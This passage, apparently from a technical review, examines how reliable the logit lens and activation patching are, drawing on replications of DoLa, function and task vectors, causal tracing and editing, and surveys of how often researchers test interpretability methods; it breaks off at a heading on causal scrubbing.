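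The DoLa paper tests its method mainly on four sizes of LLaMA, the first generation of Meta's Llama models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the combined score for truthful and informative written answers by 12 to 17 percentage points and slowed the model by at most 8%. The paper also reports a gain on MPT-7B, a model from another family, but none on GPT-2, which it attributes to GPT-2's small size.

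### What was left of the gains

Da Silva and colleagues found an error in how the original study scored multiple-choice questions. The usual way to score a candidate answer is to add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Chuang and colleagues added up the log ratios instead, without first applying the softmax that turns them into probabilities. A log-probability is never above zero, so extra tokens can't raise an answer's total. But according to Da Silva and colleagues, the log ratios were positive, so each extra token did raise it. For example, an answer with 12 tokens at 1 point each would beat one with four tokens at 2 points each.

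In TruthfulQA the right answer is sometimes the longest, so a bias towards longer answers can be mistaken for truthfulness. To demonstrate this, Da Silva and colleagues tested the model without DoLa. They made all its ordinary logits positive, added a constant to them and skipped the softmax, and the scores went up.

They then ran DoLa with correct scoring on ten models. MC1 is the share of questions on which the one right answer scores highest, and MC2 is the share of probability the model gives to the right answers when there are several. FACTOR tests whether a model scores the true continuation of a news text above false ones. Each cell shows the score without DoLa, then with it, at the best settings found.

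| Model | TruthfulQA, MC1 | TruthfulQA, MC2 | FACTOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58% → 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76% → 76% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51% → 48% |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 76% → 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 69% → 68% |
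| OLMo 7B | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 67% → 67% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 85% → 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82% → 82% |

Only Llama 1 improved on all three measures, and its MC2 score of 0.52 is well below the 0.64 in the original study. Results in the appendix suggest that the remaining gain is fragile, though Da Silva and colleagues call it substantial. The MC1 score of 0.32 comes from setting $\alpha$ to 0, which removes the cutoff. With the original value of 0.1, Llama 1 scored about 0.25, no better than without DoLa. None of the other nine models clearly beat its baseline on MC1 either.

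The correction doesn't affect the result for written answers, because there the model chooses one token at a time and the softmax doesn't change which token ranks highest. Da Silva and colleagues couldn't repeat that test because it relies on a GPT-3 judge that OpenAI no longer offers. So the 12 to 17 points may well be real for Llama 1, but nobody in this exchange has shown that they carry over to later models.

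To see why DoLa fails, Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probabilities of right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions through the layers. Both probabilities stayed near zero and then rose sharply at the same layer. This undermines the reason for contrasting layers, because if the earlier layer gives "Seattle" and "Olympia" the same probability, dividing by it can't change which one ranks higher.

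I would expect this to be part of the story, but it can't be all of it.

Da Silva and colleagues compare curves for four models, including Llama 1 and Pythia, the two that DoLa helped, so a rise shared by all four doesn't show which models benefit from DoLa. Plots of probability also hide differences that affect DoLa, because it uses ratios between probabilities. Probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.01 both look like zero on such a plot, but they differ by a factor of 100.

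### Function vectors and task vectors

The two methods based on patching try to capture a task in a single vector. Given a few examples, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo", a language model will usually give the capital of the next country. If some activation encodes the instruction "name the capital", inserting it into a prompt with no examples should make the model name the capital there too.

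Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors, which take three steps to build:

1. Run the model on many prompts with ten worked examples each, and average the output of every attention head.
2. Run it on prompts whose examples pair words at random, so that they don't reveal the task. Patch in one head's average at a time, and rank the heads by how far each patch restores the right answer.
3. Add up the averages of the top $n$ heads.

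The result is

$$v = \sum_{j \in A_n} \bar{a}_j$$

where $\bar{a}_j$ is the average output of head $j$ and $A_n$ is the set of top-ranked heads. To use it, one adds $\lambda v$ to the residual stream at some layer, where $\lambda$ sets the strength and is normally 1. (Nadaf's function vectors, some of which steered a model toward answers that the lens couldn't show, came from a simpler subtraction of averages.)

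Hendel and colleagues' task vectors need no ranking. The researcher saves the whole residual stream at one layer while the model runs a prompt with examples, then uses it to replace the stream at the same layer while the model runs a new prompt. This is an ordinary activation patch in the denoising direction, except that the two prompts contain different words.

Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation in each direction between English and four other languages. They compared each vector's accuracy at its best layer with the same model's accuracy when given five examples. If a model gets 80% right with five examples, its vector has to reach 72% to count in the 90% column below.

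| Method | At least 50% of five-example accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The figures are shares of all model-task combinations, so with default settings, function vectors came close to replacing the examples in one combination out of five.

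The search raised this from 20% to 52% by trying up to eight numbers of heads and eight strengths at every layer. In a model with 32 layers, that makes as many as 2,048 versions of each vector. Da Silva and colleagues scored the versions on 50 word pairs and kept the best one, so some of the winning versions probably scored well by chance. They describe the figures as optimistic, partly for this reason. Still, the increase means that many of the failures with default settings were due to poor tuning, in models where a working vector did exist.

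The failures don't follow a simple pattern. Translating out of English was hard in many models. Models trained further after pretraining, for example by instruction tuning, responded better to function vectors on average but worse to task vectors. Task vectors worked decently in all seven tested models with 13 billion parameters or more.

Function vectors also assume that a few heads carry the task. In GPT-J, the model that Todd and colleagues studied most closely, two of the 448 heads were enough to get nearly the best result on the capitals task. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector for the same task had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. The vector's magnitude being too small can't explain the need for more heads, because the search also tried multiplying the vector by up to 64.

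That may mean that the task is spread widely through Mistral, or that the ranking is poor. Step 2 patches one head at a time, which can miss heads that work only in combination or that have backups. If the important heads rank low, a vector will need many heads before it includes them. Choosing the heads differently, for instance by removing them in groups, would help to tell the two explanations apart.

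### What a failed steering method counts against

These results are only indirect evidence about the reliability of the logit lens and activation patching. DoLa can work only if the lens gives a meaningful reading of the earlier layer, if right answers gain more than wrong ones in the later layers, and if dividing the final layer's prediction by the earlier layer's isolates that gain. Since DoLa does nothing for Mistral, at least one of these conditions is false for that model, but we can't tell which from this result alone.

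Da Silva and colleagues blame the second, the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually. Their evidence comes from the logit lens, so their argument depends on the lens being roughly right, which it might not be. In Gemma 2 9B, the lens gave its top token a probability of nearly 1 in early layers. That is hard to believe as a prediction of the next word, and it may be the same kind of failure that Belrose and colleagues saw on BLOOM. Repeating the analysis with a tuned lens would be an easy way to check. If the right answer then rose earlier than the wrong one, the problem would be with the lens.

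The case for activation patching is clearer, because a patch that restores the right answer in GPT-J does so regardless of what happens in Mistral. Da Silva and colleagues also used patching to find that a few heads mattered for all the tasks in GPT-J, while in Llama-3.1 8B the important heads changed from task to task. This difference weakens the general claim that a handful of heads handles many such tasks in language models. That claim was an extrapolation from too few models, and a more accurate tool wouldn't have prevented it.

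### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Success at changing a model can also mislead. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, their noise-based version of activation patching, to argue that middle-layer MLPs store facts. They then edited facts in those layers, and the edits worked, which seemed to support their argument. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference by checking whether edits work best where tracing locates the particular fact.

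They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at each layer, which is the share of the lost probability that comes back on restoring the MLP outputs around that layer. Many facts had their largest effect outside the early-to-middle layers that Meng and colleagues edit, for example in layers 16 to 20. Then they used ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, to replace the fact with a false one at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the false answer's probability it achieved:

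$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

The size of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how easily the fact could be edited there. If tracing showed where to edit, the two should be positively correlated, but the correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

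Those two percentages are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME succeeds at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Results were similar for other measures of success, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL.

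Tracing did best on an artificial task that copies its set-up. The researchers added noise to the subject of the sentence, as tracing does, and trained the weights so that the model gave the right answer anyway. Tracing explained about 3% more of the variation on this task, a small but statistically reliable amount.

Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where a representation carries information about the fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what five or ten others contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to do so. They also point out that tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better than at other tokens.

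The dormant routes that Makelov and colleagues described are another reason not to conclude from a successful edit that the model stores the fact at the edited site. A more serious problem is that using tracing to choose which layer to edit gives worse results than always choosing the layer that works best on average.

### Changing a reading to see whether the output follows

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) test an interpretability tool's readings by changing them and observing what the model writes. If a tool shows how strongly an activation represents "yoga", then increasing that value should make the model write about yoga, ideally while its text stays coherent.

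The logit lens has no built-in way to increase a token's score, so the researchers added one. They applied the unembedding to an activation, raised the score for "yoga" above all the others, and mapped the scores back to an activation with a pseudoinverse, the closest such a matrix has to an inverse. The model then continued from the altered activation. They did the same with the tuned lens, adjusted features in sparse autoencoders, and added the directions found by probes. For comparison, they used steering vectors, which are computed from the difference between sentences with and without the topic, and prompts that asked the model to talk about the topic.

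The test used ten topics, including chess, coffee and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". An intervention succeeded if the topic word appeared in the output. A Llama model rated the output's coherence, and its ratings correlated with those of human raters at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model that wrote the text.

On these topics, the logit lens and tuned lens did best of the four methods, with success rates of up to about 0.5 and 0.6 while the text stayed about as coherent as usual. Stronger interventions with the logit lens made Gemma 2 name its favourite song as "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga". Bad labels hurt the results for sparse autoencoders. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes turned out to be about beans. Probes detected every topic in new sentences with 100% accuracy, but they were worse than the lenses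 at making the model write about it.

Prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the methods on every model where the team could try it, which excluded GPT-2 small because it doesn't follow instructions. Prompting also generally did better on three broader targets: religious language, gendered language and writing in French. The logit lens couldn't be used for French because no single token represents the language.

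The comparison favours the lenses because each topic is a word, success means that the word appears, and the lens intervention directly raises that word's score. Since the residual stream usually carries such a boost through to the output, the intervention could succeed even at a layer where the lens's ordinary readings are meaningless. Bhalla and colleagues found that the lenses and the sparse autoencoders moved activations in nearly unrelated directions, even when both produced the word. Several directions can evidently produce the same word, so success with one doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

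Failure is easier to interpret than success. If turning up a "coffee" feature makes the model write about beans, something is wrong with the feature or its label, and every reading of that feature should be checked.

### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Both tools need access to a model's activations, which companies don't give outsiders for closed models. Outside researchers therefore study open models and hope the findings transfer. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured part of what such transfer requires on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

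Their main test uses BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. A provider that reveals the probabilities of the likeliest tokens makes it possible to compute the log-odds of an answer:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes} \mid x) - \log P(\text{no} \mid x)$$

The log-odds $\ell$ equal the difference between the two logits, the usual metric in activation patching, but here they are measured from outside the model. The team then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much $\ell$ changed. Two models might both start at 3, a confident yes. If deleting the second sentence lowers $\ell$ to 0 in one model but only to 2.8 in the other, the models agree on the original answer but rely on different evidence.

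Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. For comparison, shuffled effects gave 0.175 and repeated runs gave at least 0.913. Models that agree on an answer thus often disagree on which sentences support it. When the team deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for deletion effects fell to 0.168.

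However, part of the gap comes from pooling the questions. Any two competent models give high log-odds when the answer is yes and low log-odds when it is no, and this alone produces a strong correlation. Splitting the questions by their correct answer gives different results.

| Questions included | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on effects of deletions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
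| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Yes, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| No, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The reversal in the last two rows is partly an artefact of keeping only the cases where both models are right, which narrows the range of log-odds being correlated. But the middle rows alone show that "same answer, different reasons" is too strong a summary for BoolQ with whole sentences.

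Some internal similarities between models were poor guides to whether deletions would affect them in the same way. The open models agreed closely on which tokens they attended to (a median of 0.904 for average attention), but attention in one model explained almost none of the effects of deletions in another (0.002). Deleting a sentence also changed the final representation by a similar amount in different models (0.843), but the models agreed much less on how far that change pointed toward yes or no (0.201). Chlenski and colleagues also applied the logit lens at every layer of the open models. Agreement on both answers and deletions was low in the early layers and emerged about halfway through the network, while agreement on random pairs of words fell with depth.

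How well one model can be used to explain another also depends on the question. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. On the third of the questions where a single sentence gave the strongest support, it identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a simple count of shared words. On the other questions, it identified the sentence 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its own answer did not help predict which group a question belonged to.

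These experiments don't test whether a circuit or a patching result transfers, because the team changed the text and not the activations. Two models could respond to deletions in the same way through different mechanisms. Disagreement is more informative, because if two models rely on different sentences, an account of which sentence matters to one will be wrong about the other. The team also had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide probabilities, so this check can't be run on many of the models people most want to understand.

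### Which parts of a finding should transfer

"The same circuit" can mean several things. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect head 9 of layer 9 to move names around in every model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which a mechanism might carry over:

- **Function.** Some component in each model does the same job.
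- **Position.** It sits at a similar depth.
- **Development.** It appears at a similar point in training.
- **Relations.** It works with the same kinds of other components.
- **Configuration.** It occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested where and when models develop attention heads that attend to the token just before the current one, which are among the simplest components. He used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each that differ only in their random seed. In every size, these heads began to form after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their layer varied much more. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

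The timing of these heads carried over better than their location, even between models that share their design and training data. However, timing was measured coarsely, with only a few checkpoints after step 1,000, and Trott looked at where the heads attend without testing what they contribute to the output. He presents these heads as an easy case, reasoning that if nothing about them transferred, a circuit like the one for IOI would be unlikely to transfer either.

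Steering with function vectors depends on a few heads doing the task and on one layer responding to the sum of their outputs. Task vectors also depend on finding the right layer. Da Silva and colleagues found that the best layer varied widely between models and tasks, so a recipe with a fixed layer and a fixed number of heads could not carry over, though a claim about function still could.

A theory of transfer would also have to predict which models will resemble each other. Trott found that larger Pythia models formed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly. Da Silva and colleagues compared their models' depth, number of heads, vocabulary, type of attention and context length, but found no clear pattern in which models were hard to steer. They suspected that a second stage of pretraining, now common, causes the late jump in the logit lens. But in OLMo, the only model whose checkpoints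 let them test this, the jump was already present after 100 billion tokens, long before the second stage began.

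## How often the methods are tested, and why not more often

Dozens of studies have tested the logit lens, activation patching or the circuits that researchers build with them. We can't infer from this how often papers that use a method to make a claim about a model also test the method. Two position papers from 2026, which argue for changes in how researchers work, include related counts, but none of those counts measures exactly how often this happens.

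### What explainability papers claim to test

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 617 papers on explainable AI, the wider field of methods for explaining what a model does. The papers appeared at three large machine learning conferences, mostly in 2023 and 2024. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each one. According to its answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test experimentally whether their explanations were faithful, and only 17% proposed a new way to evaluate explanations.

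Almost half the papers don't claim a faithfulness test, but about half of all the papers were mainly about models that are interpretable by design, which don't always need one. If a model is a short list of rules, for example, the rules are the explanation, and there is nothing separate to check. Mechanistic interpretability was the main topic of about 19% of the papers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues give no separate faithfulness figure for those. They also applied the same questions to 108 papers from ACL 2025, a language processing conference. The share of mechanistic work was higher there (27%), and 55% of the papers claimed a faithfulness test.

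The answers are also only roughly accurate. The researchers checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Because that is only about one check for each of the 20 questions, the error rate on the faithfulness question is unknown. A "yes" can also refer to very different tests. Even for image heat maps, researchers have variously randomized the model, removed parts of the input, or retrained the model without those parts, and a method can pass one of these tests and fail another.

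The bigger problem is that each faithfulness test checks a single explanation, and even many such tests don't show how reliable the method is. Suppose ten teams use the same method on ten behaviours and it finds a good circuit six times. Those six teams test their circuits, get high scores and publish. The other four assume they made a mistake and don't publish. Every published paper then reports a passed faithfulness test, and readers can't tell that the method failed four times in ten. Measuring the failure rate requires choosing the cases in advance and reporting all the results.

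None of the 20 questions was directly about how often the methods are tested. The closest was whether a paper mainly proposed a new method or mainly analyzed existing ones, and 23% of papers fell in the second group. But a paper can analyze a method without testing it, and papers that propose a new method sometimes test an old one, as the tuned lens paper did with the logit lens.

### An audit of causal claims

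Lin and Liu (2026), in another *Position* paper, looked only at mechanistic interpretability. They read ten papers for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold before a result supports a causal claim. The idea comes from economics, where someone who claims that a training scheme raised wages has to explain why the people who joined wouldn't have earned more anyway.

For activation patching, Lin and Liu name three such assumptions. The circuit must include every route by which the model produces the behaviour, the patch must not open a dormant route, and the score must capture the behaviour of interest. A large patching effect doesn't establish any of these, so Lin and Liu object when a paper treats a high score as proof of the mechanism.

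| What Lin and Liu looked for in ten papers | Yes | Partly | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A discussion of identification assumptions (yes = a section of its own) | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could have refuted the main claim | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A validation score used in place of stated assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Eight of the ten papers relied at least partly on a score where they should have stated assumptions. The two exceptions, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, are both critiques of existing methods.

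Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person did all the coding, so they don't offer the results as an estimate for the field. Some of the verdicts are also hard to accept. Lin and Liu record no test that could have refuted the main claim in the IOI paper by Wang, Variengien and colleagues. But that paper reports that its circuit failed the hardest completeness test, and its prediction that repeating the other name would cause errors could easily have turned out false. Lin and Liu also criticize the IOI paper for never engaging with a concern about dormant routes that Makelov and colleagues raised a year after it. The zero in the second row therefore depends on a very strict idea of what counts as a test.

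The lack of a section on a paper's assumptions is also weak evidence that they went unexamined. Economists expect one, but interpretability researchers have had no such convention, and a paper can discuss its assumptions under another heading.

In a follow-up, two coders assessed 30 papers, seeing only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 has a section on identification assumptions, but no one can tell that from an abstract. The coders agreed only moderately on whether a paper had a test that could refute it (Cohen's kappa of 0.52) and whether it used a score in place of assumptions (0.43). They agreed less on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions (0.26). Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements.

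Papers classed as activation patching did best. Only two of the seven made this substitution under the stricter rule, compared with all six papers on sparse autoencoders. Lin and Liu suggest that the literature on patching's illusions has made researchers who use the method more careful. That's possible, but seven papers is a small sample, and the classes are misleading. In the ten-paper audit, the only paper classed as "activation patching" was the critique by Makelov and colleagues, while the IOI paper and ACDC, which both depend on patching, were classed as "circuit discovery".

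Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions without counting. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted metrics among the field's main problems and warns of cherry-picked successes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that many proposed methods lack an adequate comparison with simple baselines, such as random activations or tests of the model's behaviour. Together, these reviews are decent evidence that papers often claim more than their checks support. But no one has measured how often researchers test the lens or patching as a method. That would mean collecting papers that use either method and recording whether each paper tests the method, or cites a test of it, on the kind of model the paper studies.

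### Why people choose a method

Little evidence supports the explanations offered for weak testing. The only survey data come from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they used an explanation method. About 71% worked in academia. Respondents could give several answers to each question.

| Question | Answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
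| Why did you choose the method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| | Popular | 47.1% |
| | Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
| How did you check the explanations? | Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| | Sanity checks | 38.2% |
| | A quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| | Did not check | 23.5% |
| What was difficult? | Not knowing how to check quality | 44.1% |
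| | Computing resources or data | 29.4% |

More respondents chose a method because it was easy or popular than because researchers had tested it. This is better evidence than conjecture because respondents reported what they had done, but it mostly concerns methods other than the ones this report covers. Of the 34 respondents, 24 had used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output, and only four had used mechanistic interpretability. The sample is also small. In it, 44.1% didn't know how to check quality, but even if the sample were random, the true share could be from about 27% to 61%.

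People who check an explanation only against expert knowledge will notice if it is absurd, but not if it is plausible and wrong. Five of the eight respondents who didn't check said they thought the explanations were probably correct because they matched what they expected. Of the 34 respondents, 26 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly, though Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied people may have been more likely to answer. Developers have less reason to test a method if its users are satisfied without tests, but nobody has measured whether they test less as a result.

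*PatchLens*, a tool that brings the two methods to non-experts, uses the plain logit lens, although its developers accept that it is less accurate than fitted alternatives such as the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. Those need fitting for each model, which would limit how many models the tool could offer. The developers also found a lens that uses the model's own unembedding easier to explain. This is a reasonable choice for a teaching tool, but it shows how a method can stay in use after better-tested versions exist.

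Before building the tool, the same team ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts. One student gave the model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:", and several layers ranked "steward" highly before the last layer ranked "co" first, presumably for "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw a firm conclusion about the model in general from this. When the team asked students what they thought of the technique, several declined to give a view or said they trusted the lens because of their dealings with the instructors.

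These were beginners at a summer school, so their answers reveal little about why professional researchers don't test more. The answers do point to a more general difficulty, because the ranked words look much the same whether the lens is working or not. Teaching can make this harder to notice. PatchLens's developers checked that every prompt in its guided part gives a readable result, so that beginners first see each method where it clearly works. The developers try to offset this by explaining each method's limits next to its output.

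### Informal publication and the reward for novelty

Da Silva and colleagues suggest another cause in the conclusion of their study of steering. They write that much of the underlying interpretability research is still shared through blog posts and other informal channels, and that it has exciting results but limited formal evaluation. They didn't count blog posts or compare them with papers.

Informal publication doesn't explain the lack of testing very well. The logit lens started informally, and the tuned lens paper tested it systematically about three years later. But activation patching came from research papers, and Zhang and Nanda's systematic study of its settings also came about three years later. DoLa, the steering method built on the logit lens, appeared at a major conference and still had a scoring error. Informal posts may well get less scrutiny, but formal publication doesn't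 guarantee that anyone will test the method.

A better-known complaint, plausible but unconfirmed, is that the field rewards novelty. The finding that 77% of papers mainly propose new methods is consistent with this, but it covers only accepted papers. If researchers mostly submit new methods, conferences will mostly publish new methods even if reviewers judge all papers equally. The survey doesn't include the acceptance rates needed to check whether reviewers favor these papers over others. Moshkovitz and colleagues call on reviewers to treat the design of evaluations as a contribution in itself.

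Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a harsher version of the complaint in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that the field's findings regularly cause excitement but that none has lasted, and that the attention it gets depends too much on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The essay is opinion, and it recommends representation engineering, a rival approach that Hendrycks works on.

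Their examples also show that people in or near the field do test interpretability methods and publish unfavorable results. They cite the random-network test of heat maps, and a study in which a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to different things when the researchers switched datasets. Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. The examples suggest, though, that tests tend to come after people are already excited about a method.

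### Missing answer keys

Unlike the other proposed causes, the lack of a known correct mechanism to compare results with is a plain fact. It probably explains part of why survey respondents reported not knowing how to check an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues list the design of trustworthy benchmarks among the open problems and ask what could measure the field's progress as ImageNet did for image recognition.

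The lack of ground truth makes validity hard to establish, but it doesn't explain why a paper would skip a test of reliability. Researchers can check whether a method gives the same circuit on new prompts, or finds an equally convincing one in a random network, without knowing how GPT-2 solves IOI. The saliency map study that made the random-network control well known dates from 2018, before the logit lens or activation patching existed. Networks with compiled mechanisms, which are known in advance, have been available since 2023.

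### What exact patching costs

Of the proposed reasons why the methods aren't tested more often, only the amount of computation required can be calculated. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components. Each of its 144 attention heads takes three separate inputs, and each input can receive the output of the token embedding and of every head and MLP in earlier layers. This gives 31,320 connections into heads, with another 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final output.

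An exact patch needs a separate run of the model for every connection, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) and *AtP* (2024) both point out. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives the general rule, in which the number of runs grows with the number of components times the number of prompts:

$$32{,}491 \text{ connections} \times 100 \text{ prompts} \approx 3.2 \text{ million runs}$$

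Patching in both directions, which is the only way to tell some AND cases from OR cases, doubles the number of passes to about 6.5 million. Edge attribution patching needs 300 in total.

Millions of runs are feasible on GPT-2 small because the model is tiny by current standards. A forward run takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 5 billion operations for 124 million parameters and a 20-token prompt. The table assumes one graphics processor that sustains 10 trillion operations per second, a rate that current data-centre chips can exceed.

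| Model | Connections | Runs, one direction | Runs, both directions | Rough time, one direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 3.2 million | 6.5 million | Half an hour |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 million | 159 million | 319 million | Two months |

Actual code would take longer than this estimate, which leaves out the overhead of patching single connections. Still, compute alone can't be the reason a test is missing on GPT-2 small, the model on which researchers have done much of this work. Compute is a real obstacle on Llama-3.1-8B. It has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small and 49 times as many connections, so the same sweep takes around 3,000 times the compute. Repeating the sweep with another metric or another way of corrupting the prompt would take still more.

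Gradient estimates don't completely remove the problem either. After the forward and backward passes, the program still has to combine every sending component with every receiving one at each token position. According to *AtP*, this step already takes more compute than the passes on Pythia-2.8B.

Some tests take almost no extra work. Someone who has saved the effect of each connection on each prompt can resample the prompts and average again without rerunning the model. Other tests mainly take people's time. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. A team that has spent months on one circuit may not want to spend as long again checking whether the method would have led them to a different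 one.

Ten of the survey's 34 respondents had trouble with computing resources or data. But the question was about using the methods, and testing them may be harder or easier, so it is hard to judge from the survey how much these problems limit testing.

### The case for using tools that nobody has certified

One can also doubt that the tools need more testing. On this view, the lens and patching serve to generate ideas, and researchers need to test their findings, however they arrived at them. Similarly, a biologist can follow up something seen through a poor microscope, as long as a better instrument confirms it before publication.

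*PatchLens* says that researchers run single prompts mainly to build intuition for later experiments, and that they base their conclusions on many prompts. Zhang and Wang describe a similar approach to patching, in which researchers screen a whole model with estimates that take little compute, then run exact interventions only on a short list of components.

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who criticize current practice, respond to three arguments in its defense: that the field is too young for firm foundations, that quick methods bring useful results sooner, and that theory may follow practice, as it did in deep learning. They reply to the third that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because a better network made fewer errors, and that explanation methods have no such signal. This reply is good for the logit lens, since people disagree about what a correct reading would be, but weaker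 for attribution patching, since anyone can compare its results with those of the exact patch.

They also concede that their criticism is aimed mainly at methods promoted as useful to developers, doctors or regulators, and much less at research that studies a model's internals to understand deep learning. Much of the work with the logit lens and activation patching is research of this second kind. Lin and Liu likewise exempt papers that describe findings without making causal claims.

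The defence works only if researchers actually confirm the idea, using a method that doesn't depend on the tool that suggested it. A reader's comment under the essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott gives an unreviewed example. The commenter had fine-tuned a small Llama model on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius and found 15 features specific to the new training. All 15 looked convincing through the logit lens, but removing 13 of them barely changed the model's predictions.

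Confirming a screen's results with exact patching can also reveal its false alarms but not the components it missed. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 components matter for some behaviour, and a quick screen flags 20, of which eight matter. Exact patching of those 20 removes the 12 false alarms, so the final list looks perfect, but it lacks two components that nobody patched. In GPT-2, for example, a top-20 list from attribution patching would have missed an important head that detects repeated names. An untested tool is therefore safe enough for suggesting that a component matters, but it's a poor basis for saying that a circuit is complete or that a model has no representation of something.

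A study can also stop at exploration. Leavitt and Morcos complained in 2020 that parts of the interpretability literature put building intuition ahead of falsifiable hypotheses. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) revisits the complaint and concludes that causal and mechanistic work does better, because its claims are more often at least weakly or moderately falsifiable, but that many current mechanistic interpretations still fall short.

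Another reply to the critics is that testing is already becoming more common. Much of the work that tests circuits against resampled prompts, random networks and other models has appeared since 2025. Méloux and colleagues published their variance analysis of circuit discovery in October 2025, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* followed in June 2026. The survey of 617 papers mostly predates this work, so its figures may already be out of date.

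But the field has also grown. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, mechanistic interpretability was the main topic of 20% of the explainability papers at ICLR 2024 and 30% a year later, when there were also more explainability papers overall. Critical studies may have become more common only because studies of every kind have. Nobody has yet measured whether the share of work that tests its methods has risen.

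## What a rigorous test would require

Most of the checks for a rigorous test already exist, and several groups have proposed ways to make them standard. The proposals catch different errors, so an explanation can pass one and still be wrong in a way that another would reveal.

### Causal scrubbing

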